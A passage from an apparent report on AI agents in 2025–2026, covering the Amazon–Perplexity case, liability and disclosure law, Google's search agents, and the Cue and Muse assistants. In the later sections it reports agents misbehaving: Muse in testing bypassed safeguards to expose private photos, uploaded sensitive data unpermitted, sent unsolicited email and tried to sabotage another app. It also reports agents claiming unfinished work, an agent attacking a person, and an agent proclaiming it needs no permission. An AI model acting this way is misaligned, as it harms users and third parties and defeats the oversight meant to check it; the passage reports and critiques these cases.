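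Social networks tend to allow automation if the account's operator declares it. Discord provides a separate type of account for bots, with a visible label, and forbids automating ordinary user accounts. X lets an automated account carry a label that links to the person who runs it, and requires permission for bots that use AI to reply to people. Rules like these give readers someone to complain to, but an owner who wants to pass an agent off as a person will leave the label off.

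### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important legal dispute so far concerns delegated access. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. In October 2025 Amazon wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, complaining that the company had concealed its agent's activity and ignored repeated requests to stop (Amazon, 2025). *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to add to the agent's requests a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

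Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She reasoned that the agent had the user's permission but not Amazon's, according to Courthouse News. Perplexity appealed, and the courts suspended the order before it took effect, pending the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

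The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

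The judges therefore concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". They distinguished this case from an earlier one that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers, and focused on whether it was authorised. The judges also worried that reading a criminal law broadly could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser.

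EFF, a digital rights group that had submitted a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already described the March decision as a "shockingly poor effort" to apply hacking law to agents. Their approval is understandable, since Amazon's theory would have let a website decide which software its customers could use, backed by criminal law. But under the ruling, two agents could place the same order for the same customer and be treated differently because one runs on a laptop and the other in a data centre. More and more agents run on their providers' computers, and the court left open how the law applies to them.

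The decision is also preliminary. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it leaves room for claims based on contract and other civil wrongs. Amazon can still enforce its terms of use, but its customers are the ones who agreed to them, and suing customers would presumably be worse for business than suing Perplexity. Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts but then changed its mind, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

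On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity's agent and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, alleging that what Perplexity told the appeals court was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling relied on a description of what those servers did, so the allegation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

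Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon did not need a court order to impose the block, which shows how much control a large website has over agents even after losing in court.

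### Who is bound by an agent's contracts

No US or EU law treats an AI agent as a legal person, so an agent cannot own property, owe money or be sued. Legal responsibility for what it does can fall only on a person or company behind it.

US law dealt with automated contracts long before language models. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract remains valid even if an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, adds that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. An owner who gives an agent a wallet and tells it to hire a projector will therefore usually have to pay for it.

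The outcome is less clear if the agent exceeds its instructions. If the owner allowed $50 and the agent agreed to pay $400, the shop could argue that the owner had put the agent in a position to make the deal. The owner could reply that the limit was visible and the shop ignored it. An AP2 mandate would help settle this dispute, because it shows what limit the shop received. The uniform act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but that protects the human at the shop more than the agent's owner.

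Paying by credit card may not protect the owner either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A bank could argue that an owner who gave an agent the card had given it authority, even if the agent then bought the wrong thing.

The EU has no single contract law. Its E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts, and national law decides whether a contract made by an agent binds its owner. Consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, which would let them undo many of an agent's bad purchases. There are exceptions for services on a fixed date, which might include hiring a room.

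### Who is liable for harm

A court would be more likely to ask whether the owner, the provider or another company was careless in building, instructing or supervising an AI agent than to apply the old rule that a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. The IAPP applies that rule, which would make the owner responsible. The result is often sensible, but the rule developed for people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

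In a 2024 case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger incorrect advice about fares. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including fault where the law requires it.

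This would matter in a case like Scott Shambaugh's. The owner of MJ Rathbun denied ordering the attack on him, but had told the agent to respond to comments without asking. In California, the owner's defense could not rest solely on the claim that the agent acted on its own, and a court could consider whether that instruction was careless. Shambaugh would first have to find the owner, who is still anonymous. The credentials in the table above would not help if the owner had chosen not to use them.

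The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not damage to a reputation or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help someone whom an agent had insulted or overcharged. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect volunteers who work on programs such as OpenClaw. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025, leaving most other claims to national law.

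### What banks must check

A bank can't accept an agent as its customer. US rules require banks to collect a customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. When a company opens an account, the bank must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. EU anti-money-laundering rules also require banks to identify the customer and the people who ultimately own or control a company. An agent can operate the account once the bank has a person's identity on file.

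Software can create the key to a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission. Identity checks usually come when somebody exchanges the tokens for ordinary money through a regulated company. An agent that earns and spends only stablecoins could avoid these checks for a long time, although the companies that issue major stablecoins can freeze the coins.

### When an agent must say that it is one

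The EU's rule is broader. Since August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Free and open-source systems must comply too. Someone in Lyon who receives an email from an AI booking agent should therefore learn that software wrote it. The duty falls on whoever develops the system or supplies it under their own name. This will be hard to apply when an owner has assembled an agent from a free harness, a rented model and their own persona file.

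The US has no general federal requirement to disclose that someone is dealing with AI. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose it at the start of high-risk conversations.

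These laws leave large gaps. Luna, the manager of Andon Market in San Francisco, decided not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI. California's bot law does not obviously apply, because a job interview involves neither a vote nor an ordinary sale.

### Did Manfred incorporate itself?

In spring 2026 ClawBank, the project that created an AI agent called Manfred, announced that the agent had formed its own company. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said this was, to ClawBank's knowledge, the first time an AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the process. Posts on X in Manfred's name included the line "I do not need permission to exist" and listed a tax number, an insured bank account, a digital wallet and a manifesto (da Costa, in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*).

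The agent could well have done the paperwork. Forming a US company mostly means choosing a name, completing a short form and paying a fee, and many states accept all of this online. An agent that can use a browser and receive email should be able to do this, especially if a filing service submits the documents. But the claim goes beyond paperwork, and da Costa's article doesn't identify who signed anything.

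To get a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service, a company must name a "responsible party" who controls it, and for a private business that must be a human being. The bank would also have needed to identify a person with control. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, every director of a corporation must be human. If Manfred has the accounts its makers describe, either a person agreed to be named on the forms or the forms were false.

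Some legal scholars see another route. Shawn Bayern has argued that the flexible rules for limited liability companies could let founders write an agreement requiring the company to follow software's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Courts have not settled whether this would work, and a person would still have to set up the company. The theory offers little support for Conder's claim, because he describes a corporation with a conventional bank account.

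The incorporation papers, the tax application and the bank's record of who controls the account would settle the matter. They would list the people who can close the company and whom a creditor would pursue if Manfred failed to pay.

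## Search companies build agents, and what has shifted so far, 2025–2026

Google has added a series of actions to a search engine that most people already used, whereas people who run OpenClaw or give an agent a crypto wallet sought out an agent. Use of Google's products is therefore good evidence of whether ordinary users will hand over errands when it takes only a tap, although other changes in search are easy to mistake for delegation.

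### From phone calls to hotel bookings

Google Search began phoning businesses for all its US users in July 2025. Stein (2025) explained in *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* that someone who searched for "pet groomers near me" could tap "Have AI check pricing". The software called several groomers, asked about prices and appointments, and put the answers in one list. The user still had to pick a groomer and book.

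In November Google extended the calls to shops, so that people could find out whether a toy was in stock nearby. It also began buying items for shoppers. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) describes a shopper choosing an item, size, colour and price. When the price falls far enough, Google notifies the shopper and, at some US shops, offers to buy the item on the shop's website with Google Pay. It buys only after the shopper confirms the purchase and delivery details. If the price drops overnight, the purchase has to wait until the shopper wakes up, whereas under AP2 an agent could buy straight away within limits the shopper had signed in advance.

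Google also announced "agentic" booking that month, though the term was an overstatement. AI Mode, Google's answer engine, searched several booking sites for available tables, tickets and appointments, then gave the user links to finish the booking on those sites (Farago, 2025, *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search*). In August 2026 Google started letting US users book hotels without leaving AI Mode, which saves some typing but still leaves every decision to the user. The user chooses a room, checks the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay, and the hotel or travel site remains the seller and handles any complaints (Byers, 2026, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*).

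### A request that stays open

An ordinary search ends when the results appear. If the only room free on Thursday seats 12, someone looking for a bigger one has to search again tomorrow. With a standing request, the user describes the room once, and the software repeats the search and sends a message when it finds one that fits.

In May 2026, Google announced information agents, which keep searching on a user's behalf. Google's *A new era for AI Search* gives the example of a flat hunter who lists every requirement and then waits for suitable listings. Since 2003, Google Alerts has emailed people about new pages containing their keywords. The main advance is that a language model can now judge whether a listing meets a long set of requirements and summarize what has changed. Montti (2026), in *Google's Liz Reid Discusses Persistent Autonomous Search*, describes a Google patent with six ways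 to trigger such a search.

Failures are also harder to notice with a standing request than with a search. If an agent watching for flats sends no alert, the user can't tell whether there are no suitable flats or the agent has missed one, and may find out only after someone else has rented it. A person who searches and finds nothing can try other words or another website.

Paid subscribers got information agents first, and everyone else with access to AI Mode got them at the end of September. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* that Search would also start suggesting things to monitor. Information agents start work without a new prompt, much like an OpenClaw agent on a heartbeat. But they mostly search and report, so they are closer to an answer engine that runs on a timer than to an agent that completes errands.

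### Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark, which Google announced at the same time, can complete errands. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), an owner can ask it to check every credit card statement for new subscriptions, or to collect deadlines from a school's emails and send both parents a daily list. It runs on Google's computers, so it keeps working after the owner closes their laptop.

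Spark has delegated access to its owner's Gmail and documents, with no setup needed. It also has a dedicated Gmail address, but this is for the owner to email it tasks (The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026)). Google already holds many people's mail, calendars, passwords and payment cards, so Spark avoids most of the sign-up problems that held back agents in the AI Village. The disadvantage, as with any delegated access, is that an attacker who misled Spark could reach a lot of the owner's data. Google says it designed Spark to ask before spending money or sending email.

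Google at first offered Spark only to testers and to US subscribers on its most expensive AI plan, which cost $100 a month. In October a "Task" button for it appeared on the Gemini app's home screen (Kerns's *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (2026)). In mid-November Google renamed it Tasks and made it free in the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. By then it could phone shops to compare prices, log in to websites with the owner's saved passwords, and pay with Google Pay with the owner's explicit approval (商傳媒's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026)).

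Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, had it call car dealers to arrange a service for his family's minivan. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) reports that the free version is open to hundreds of millions of people, though many of them may never switch from "Chat" to "Tasks".

Tasks may also test how hacking law applies to an agent that runs on its provider's computers, a question the Amazon case left open.

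### The roadmap for a "personal knowledge agent"

On 30 November 2026 news broke of a Google plan to combine the search engine, the chatbot and the agent. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, had shared the plan for 2027 and beyond with some employees in October, and Business Insider obtained it. In an email to staff, Reid described the aim as moving Search "from primarily finding to also doing".

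The first requirement is information about the user. TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026) lists favourite sources, subscriptions, apps, interests and current projects among the things Google wants Search to learn. Google would use this information to answer more personal questions, drawing on textbooks and expert medical material that has been hard for Search to get. Search would also update people on their interests without being asked, and eventually act for them.

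Google wants Discover, its personalised feed, to cover events that matter to a user "even if no one has written about the topic before". This part of the plan seems particularly risky because readers may have no article to check, whereas they can open a linked page if they doubt an AI Overview. In May, critics of Google's redesigned search box already worried that it would make information harder to trace to its source and leave users with less control, according to GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026).

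The roadmap has no launch date or rollout schedule (EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026)), and Google declined to comment. It is good evidence of what Reid, Google's search chief, wants to build, but not of whether users want it. Reid seems aware of the difference, since she mentioned "shifting user sentiment" and people's fatigue with low-quality content in the email (McNeal's *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* (2026)).

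### From links to written answers

The phrase "the move from search to agents" often covers three separate changes. A person may read an answer on Google instead of opening a link, ask ChatGPT instead of Google, or have software finish a whole errand. Someone can read Google's answers every day without ever having software run an errand for them.

The evidence is strongest for the move from links to written answers. In March 2026, the search analytics company SISTRIX found that the share of searches leading to a click on the top result had fallen from 27% to 11%, a drop of about 59%. PPC Land (2026), which reported the finding, attributes the fall to Google's AI features. In November, Search Engine Land reported on another study that found a 44% fall during 2026. Both studies found a large fall, but its exact size is uncertain because they may well cover different searches and periods.

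AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 estimates of web traffic. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that its usage had grown by 478%. Google said in May that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users. This figure and the 6.8% can both be right, because someone who opens AI Mode once a month counts as a monthly user even if they do nearly all their searching elsewhere.

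The 6.8% also understates how often people read AI-written answers, since AI Overviews appear above ordinary results without anyone entering AI Mode. But the growth overstates how many people have deliberately switched. Since May, typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview has taken users straight into AI Mode, and some of them probably just wanted to ask a second question. The search consultant Marie Haynes tried a follow-up question and found no need to click on any of the websites (PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* (2026)).

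Publishers see the change as a loss of visitors from search. Search engines supplied 12% of page views for North American publishers in the third quarter of 2026, a smaller share than a year earlier, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. But Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share doesn't prove that search sent fewer readers. If a newspaper gets 20 of its 100 page views from search one year and 20 of 160 the next, search's share falls from 20% to 12.5% even though it supplied the same number of views. The fall in clicks on top results makes a real loss likely, but measuring it requires counts of visits.

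### From Google to other assistants

People have added ChatGPT to their habits more than they have replaced Google with it. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). This is strong evidence that few of them have abandoned Google, but weak evidence of how much they use it, because someone who went from ten searches a day to one a week would still be in the 95%. Other research that Southern cites did find fewer searches and clicks.

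Total use of assistants also doesn't show how far people have moved from search to AI. One usage report counted 76 billion AI sessions a month but dropped its earlier comparison with search engines because it could no longer reliably compare searching with AI to using a search engine (Southern, 2026, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*).

The comparison is hard because someone might use a single ChatGPT session to find a venue, draft the invitation and fix a spreadsheet, and only the first of these resembles a search. Conversations in AI Mode also take place inside a search engine, so they could count as either search or AI. Whether Google looks safe or search seems to be collapsing depends on how they are counted, even though people are doing the same thing. Dropping the comparison was better than publishing a precise number that depended on this choice.

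The same report found that AI assistants were sending more visitors to websites than before but still supplied only a small share of traffic. That share may understate how much people use assistants to look things up, since an assistant that answers a question fully gives the user less reason to visit a website.

### From finding to delegating

There is much less evidence about delegation. In December 2025, Jeremy Yang of Harvard and colleagues at Perplexity published one of the first large studies of it, using anonymised records from Perplexity's Comet browser. They counted a request as agentic if the assistant controlled the browser or acted through another service, such as email or a calendar. This excludes requests that only produced a written answer.

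Use of the agent was disproportionately high among early adopters, people in richer and better-educated countries, and people in fields such as technology, finance, marketing and academia. Productivity and learning made up 57% of agentic requests. The two largest of the narrower categories, online courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. About 55% of requests were personal, 30% were for work and 16% for education.

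These people had chosen a new browser with an agent in it, so they were probably much keener on delegation than the average Google user. The percentages describe how they divided up their agentic requests, so they don't measure what share of all searching had turned into delegation or how many tasks the agent finished correctly. "Shopping" could mean comparing products as well as buying them.

The best-known attempt to let people buy things inside a chatbot went badly. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, with other shops to follow. In March 2026 it moved away from this design, saying the first version had not been flexible enough. It let shops use their own checkouts and concentrated on helping people find products. Daniel Danker, an executive at Walmart, told Wired that people were about a third as likely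 to buy an item sold inside ChatGPT as one that linked to Walmart's website.

Instant Checkout was mostly a new place to pay, since the user still chose the product and pressed the button, so the episode is not evidence that people don't want agents to shop for them. Walmart's website also remembers a customer's basket, address and delivery preferences. The episode does show that people can be happy to find a product through an assistant and still prefer to buy it elsewhere. Google's booking features, which for a long time sent users to partner sites for the last step, fit that preference better.

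Two holiday shopping figures also need careful reading, because both could rise without any agent completing a purchase. Adobe reported that visits to US shopping sites from AI services rose by 805% on Black Friday 2025 compared with the year before, but these were people following links, and the increase started from a low base. Salesforce estimated that AI and agents "influenced" 20% of orders worldwide that season, but its definition included product recommendations and customer service chats on shops' own websites. The estimate could therefore include orders from shoppers who saw a recommendation and bought the product themselves.

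### Three counts that don't add up

Much of the confusion comes from adding together referrals, bot visits and completed tasks. A referral is a person's visit to a website through a link in an assistant. A bot visit is a page request made by software. A completed task is an errand that an agent has done for someone.

Suppose three people each need to hire a projector. Ana asks ChatGPT, follows a link to a hire shop and leaves without booking. Ben's agent opens 15 pages at five shops and gives up. Chloe's agent opens two pages and hires a projector. Together they produce one referral, 17 bot visits and one completed task. These counts measure different things, so adding them up to 19 is meaningless, and 15 of the 19 come from Ben's agent, the less successful of the two.

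The shops may not be able to tell which is which. If Ben's agent runs in his own browser, as Comet does, its visits can look like his. If Chloe had used an information agent, it might have checked the shop every day for a month before she needed to do anything. If she had then booked from a link in its alert, the shop might not have connected the sale with search. PPC Land notes that marketing teams didn't design their tracking for customers who arrive this way.

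Counting completed tasks would be the most useful measure, but normally only the agent's provider and the business it deals with have the records. Those records might differ, since a provider can record a booking as done when the hotel has no record of it, just as agents in the Village reported work that never happened. A good count would require matching the agent's log with the business's, subtracting cancellations and returns, and noting how often the owner had to step in.

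### Will agents replace search?

The case for agents replacing search is that many searches are only a means to something else. If an agent can find a seminar room, book it and put it in the calendar, the person no longer needs the half-dozen searches that would have taken. Standing requests would remove even more searches, because people who check for flats every morning could leave that to an agent. Because of written answers, users have already become used to accepting a result without opening the pages behind it, and letting an agent make the booking is a natural next step.

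Forrester (2026) argues a version of this view in *The Traffic Pool Is Shrinking*. He says the total number of website visits from Google and AI assistants is falling, so it matters less than people think which of them sends more. He thinks businesses will start to make up for the lost visits through agents that complete purchases. This is plausible for a hire shop, which earns the same from Chloe's agent as from Chloe, but it offers little to a newspaper that depends on people seeing its adverts.

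Agents may add to search rather than replace it, since people have so far used new tools alongside the old ones. Google reported in May that queries reached a record high in the previous quarter, even as AI Mode was growing quickly. Agents also do errands that a search could not, such as phoning six groomers, and run their own searches along the way. Many searches involve no errand, and someone looking up a medical diagnosis or last night's match may want to do the reading themselves.

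The record number of queries is weaker evidence than it looks. In Similarweb's data, the average number of prompts in an AI Mode session more than doubled between January and October. If Google counts every follow-up as a query, a person planning a trip can produce five queries where they once typed two and opened several websites, so the total would rise even though they had no more to look up. Google also has an obvious interest in telling investors that AI is expanding search.

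For now, the evidence better fits the view that agents are adding to search than the view that they are replacing it. People use Google and ChatGPT together, and the clearest change in how they use Google is that they open fewer links. But almost all of that evidence comes from before November 2026, when using Google's agent generally required a paid subscription. Agents could replace search quickly for a narrow group of tasks, such as rebooking a dentist appointment, and hardly at all for others.

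To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they got a free agent. For each errand, they could record how many searches the person made, whether the agent finished it and whether the person checked the result. Someone might stop searching for hotels but start searching for reviews of whatever the agent chose. Researchers might then conclude from bookings that the agent had replaced search, or from the number of queries that nothing had changed.

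## Agents sold with their own email, phone and wallet, autumn 2026

Google's agent works through accounts that its owner already has. In September 2026, two other companies launched agents for consumers. Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September, also acts through the user's own email, calendar and shopping accounts. Cue, which the startup Manus launched on 28 September, instead gives each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer.

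Manus, founded in China and now based in Singapore, became known in 2025 for an agent that produced reports, slides and websites. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion at the end of that year, but Beijing ordered the companies to cancel the deal in April 2026, according to Constantin's *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email, phone* (2026). Meta says it developed Muse internally from early 2026, when it was also absorbing Manus. Huxiu's *Manus续了一命* (2026) found no public evidence that Muse uses Manus's code or models.

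### What belongs to the agent

Manus's launch announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), is the main source for what Cue can do. An agent can send messages, pay within a budget the user sets, and take the user's calls and leave a summary in the app. The user can put several agents in a group chat and give them a shared goal. In Manus's example, one agent researches venues for a product launch in New York, another makes a shortlist, and a third drafts the slides, while the user makes the final decision. At a restaurant, the user can scan a QR code and have an agent order or hold a place in the queue.

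Manus had issued email addresses before, but for tasks rather than agents. In one example from Manus, an address for invoices accepts any message with "Invoice" in the subject line and a PDF attached, and Manus runs a fixed instruction to extract the number, date, amount and supplier. Google similarly gave Gemini Spark an address so that its owner could email it work. A Cue agent can use its address to email other people and receive their replies.

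In a post reported in ifeng's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026), Manus founder Xiao Hong suggested that something with enough intelligence and its own phone number, email, payments and computer might be called a "person". If so, he wrote, the app around it should change too, for example by letting many people and bots share a group. Treating an agent as a person may be a useful way to design an app, but it doesn't change who owes the money when the agent books a room.

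Another founder, Zihao of the startup Ambi, doubts that giving an agent a name and a face is the best approach. He would rather the AI become a double of its user, built from long knowledge of their life and work. That requires far more personal information than an agent with an empty inbox starts with.

Muse is closer to Zihao's idea. It has its own browser and computer in the cloud, where it can write code, start helper agents and run scheduled tasks after the user closes the app. But Huxiu describes it primarily as the user's representative because, with permission, it works inside the user's existing mailbox, Instagram and Facebook accounts. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list and remembers what each dinner guest can't eat. A Cue agent could write the same list, but somebody would have to send it the recipe and tell it about the guests.

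### One errand in Cue

Suppose someone asks a Cue agent to book a room for Thursday's talk and gives it a budget of $80. The agent opens a browser on its own computer, finds three venues and emails them from its own address. Manus's announcement doesn't describe an approval screen for outgoing email. A user who wants to read the messages first can ask to in the request, though the agent might still overlook that instruction.

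The library replies that it has a room for 20 and wants a $60 deposit. The user can choose among the venues, as in the New York example, or let the agent choose. The agent can pay the $60 without asking again because it is within the budget, but it should not pay a $100 deposit unless the user raises the limit.

On Wednesday the librarian rings the number on the booking to say the projector is broken. The agent takes the call and leaves a summary in the app. The user can ring the librarian back, tell the agent to hire a projector, or do nothing.

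The user depends heavily on that summary because only the agent heard the call on their side. If the agent told the librarian that the speaker could manage without a projector and left this out of the summary, the user might not find out until Thursday. The user could have intervened at several points after setting the task and budget, but didn't have to.

### Who approves the payment

Muse asks for approval more often. According to Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses to pay, the user must approve the total in the chat before every purchase. Muse then pays with the user's saved card or other saved payment method at the more than a million businesses that accept Link. For other shops, Link issues a virtual card that works only once, for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the underlying payment details.

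A user who approves each purchase's total would probably notice a $600 deposit for a $60 room, but could easily approve $60 for the wrong Thursday. A budget is more convenient for someone who makes ten small purchases a week, since they set one limit instead of answering ten requests, but they may not notice a bad purchase until later.

Link lets users approve either the amount of each purchase or a budget that the agent can spend by itself (*Give your agent a wallet you control*). The difference between Cue and Muse is therefore a product decision rather than a technical limit.

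An agent's "own" wallet may also have no balance of its own. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that Link's one-time cards draw on the cards and bank accounts already in the user's wallet. TMTPost's *Cue一周实测*, an October review, says some reviews connect Cue's wallet to Link as well, though Manus had not fully explained the arrangement. If those reviews are right, only the budget limits a loss, because there is no separate balance to run out. Manus's announcement doesn't specify whether the budget covers one purchase, a month or everything the agent ever spends.

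Stripe says that Link also helps power payments for two other agents, Grok Bot and Instinct. It doesn't say which of the two approval settings they use, and its statement is weak evidence about anything other than payment.

| | Cue | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The agent's own address | The user's mailbox, if the user connects it |
| Computer | The agent's own, in the cloud | The agent's own, in the cloud |
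| Money | A wallet for each agent | The user's Link account |
| What it does unasked | Keeps working after the user logs out, and takes calls | Follows long-term goals and reacts to events |
| Approval | Needed in advance for the budget | Needed for each purchase, and sometimes before it sends an email |
| Spending limit | The budget | The total the user has just approved |

Nearly everything in the table comes from the companies that sell these products. TMTPost's test supports the claim about Cue's email, but its reviewers could not get Cue's wallet to work.

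### What the other person knows, and what is left behind

An email from Muse appears under its user's name, while one from a Cue agent at least comes from an address other than the user's. Manus does not say in its announcement whether agents disclose that they are AI in emails or phone calls.

Phone calls are the harder case because the librarian who rings about the projector expects to reach whoever booked the room. A synthetic voice that doesn't identify itself could mislead the librarian for the whole call. The EU's disclosure rule would apply to a product like this, but California's bot law would barely cover an agent that rents a room for its user.

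Separate accounts also make it harder to stop using an agent. Someone who leaves Muse keeps the mailbox, including the booking confirmations and receipts. With Cue, the library's confirmation went to the agent's address. If the agent also opened an account on the library's website, password resets would go to that address too, and a user who gave up the agent could lose the library account.

If the company later gives a user's phone number to someone else, that person might receive calls or login codes meant for the first user. Manus doesn't explain in its announcement what happens to addresses, numbers or unfinished tasks when a user leaves. Before leaving, a careful user would move important accounts to an address of their own and cancel running tasks, since logging out doesn't stop an agent.

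### A week with Cue

TMTPost's reviewers paid for a Cue Pro membership and tested Cue for a week from China. Cue was not designed for use there, and Manus was still preparing a Chinese version, so the reviewers warn that users in Cue's target markets may get different results.

Email worked best. The agent promptly reported new messages, summarised them and replied to several test emails with little need for correction. But the phone and wallet, two of the four accounts that set Cue apart, both required an international account, and the reviewers could not activate either. Manus had not published a list of countries where the phone numbers worked or confirmed whether the wallet was limited to places such as the US.

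The agents worked together poorly. In group chats it was often unclear which agent was replying to which, or who was supposed to finish the job. Instructions the user gave one agent privately didn't always reach the others. The reviewers also asked Cue and two Chinese assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's WorkBuddy, for a fourth-quarter publicity plan. Cue's plan was not noticeably better, though the reviewers note that the comparison was not entirely fair, since Cue is designed to coordinate agents and the other two simply deliver the plan.

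Cue did better at turning information into calendar entries. It extracted dates from text and pictures, and its scheduling agent worked with its email agent to find appointments in messages and confirm them. But when the reviewers deliberately created a clash in the calendar, Cue didn't detect it until they had reminded it repeatedly.

The test also showed that agents with their own identity are limited by which services let them in. Cue could not reach WeChat or QQ, where many people in China get messages from schools, employers and landlords. Alibaba's Qwen Go!, which opened to a limited number of applicants on 13 October, acts under the user's identity instead. It can work inside Alibaba's own services, and in press tests it claimed compensation for a delayed flight and a refund after a price drop on the shopping site Taobao.

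Borrowed accounts don't guarantee entry either, as Meta discovered when Amazon blocked Muse.

### Muse's failures in testing

Meta employees ran into serious problems with Muse before its release. Lacsina's *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money and work* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on internal posts about them. The posts described an agent uploading sensitive information without permission and, in another case, an agent getting around safeguards and exposing someone's personal iCloud photos. The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) adds that Muse had at least once sent unsolicited emails and tried to sabotage another app its user was building.

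Meta did not comment on the specific incidents Reuters described. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said the company had delayed Muse to improve its security, and that nobody could guarantee it would never make a mistake. Meta's main defence is to keep the agent and the user's connected data on a dedicated virtual computer. A second AI system, Sentinel, oversees Muse's access to anything outside that computer and asks the user for permission when necessary. Meta also hides passwords from Muse.

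These precautions are sensible, but only some address the failures employees reported. Hiding a password doesn't protect the photos behind it if the agent can log in. Approving purchases doesn't help either, because none of the reported incidents involved a payment. Sentinel would have to recognise that an upload was improper, which is harder than comparing a price with a limit. If it runs on a model similar to Muse's, it may also share some of Muse's blind spots, as Anthropic's AI chief executive did with its AI shopkeeper.

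The incidents happened in testing, and Meta may have fixed their causes before the launch. Reuters's account is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong with this kind of access than of how often Muse fails now.

Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, advises people to "start narrow" and give an agent more access only as it earns their trust. He booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account. He tells people trying out several agents not to give any of them permanent access to their email. He says consumers need to be more careful than companies because they have no security team to step in. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, warned that giving agents access to emails, documents and passwords invites mistakes and manipulation.

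A Muse user could follow this advice by connecting a calendar but not a mailbox, though Muse would then be less useful for tasks such as finding an old receipt. Cue's agents have the advantage of starting with less access. That advantage shrinks once users start forwarding mail to them, and the scheduling feature that impressed TMTPost's reviewers gives users a good reason to do so. An agent with its own address also has to deal with whatever strangers send it, as Ash did.

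### How many people use them

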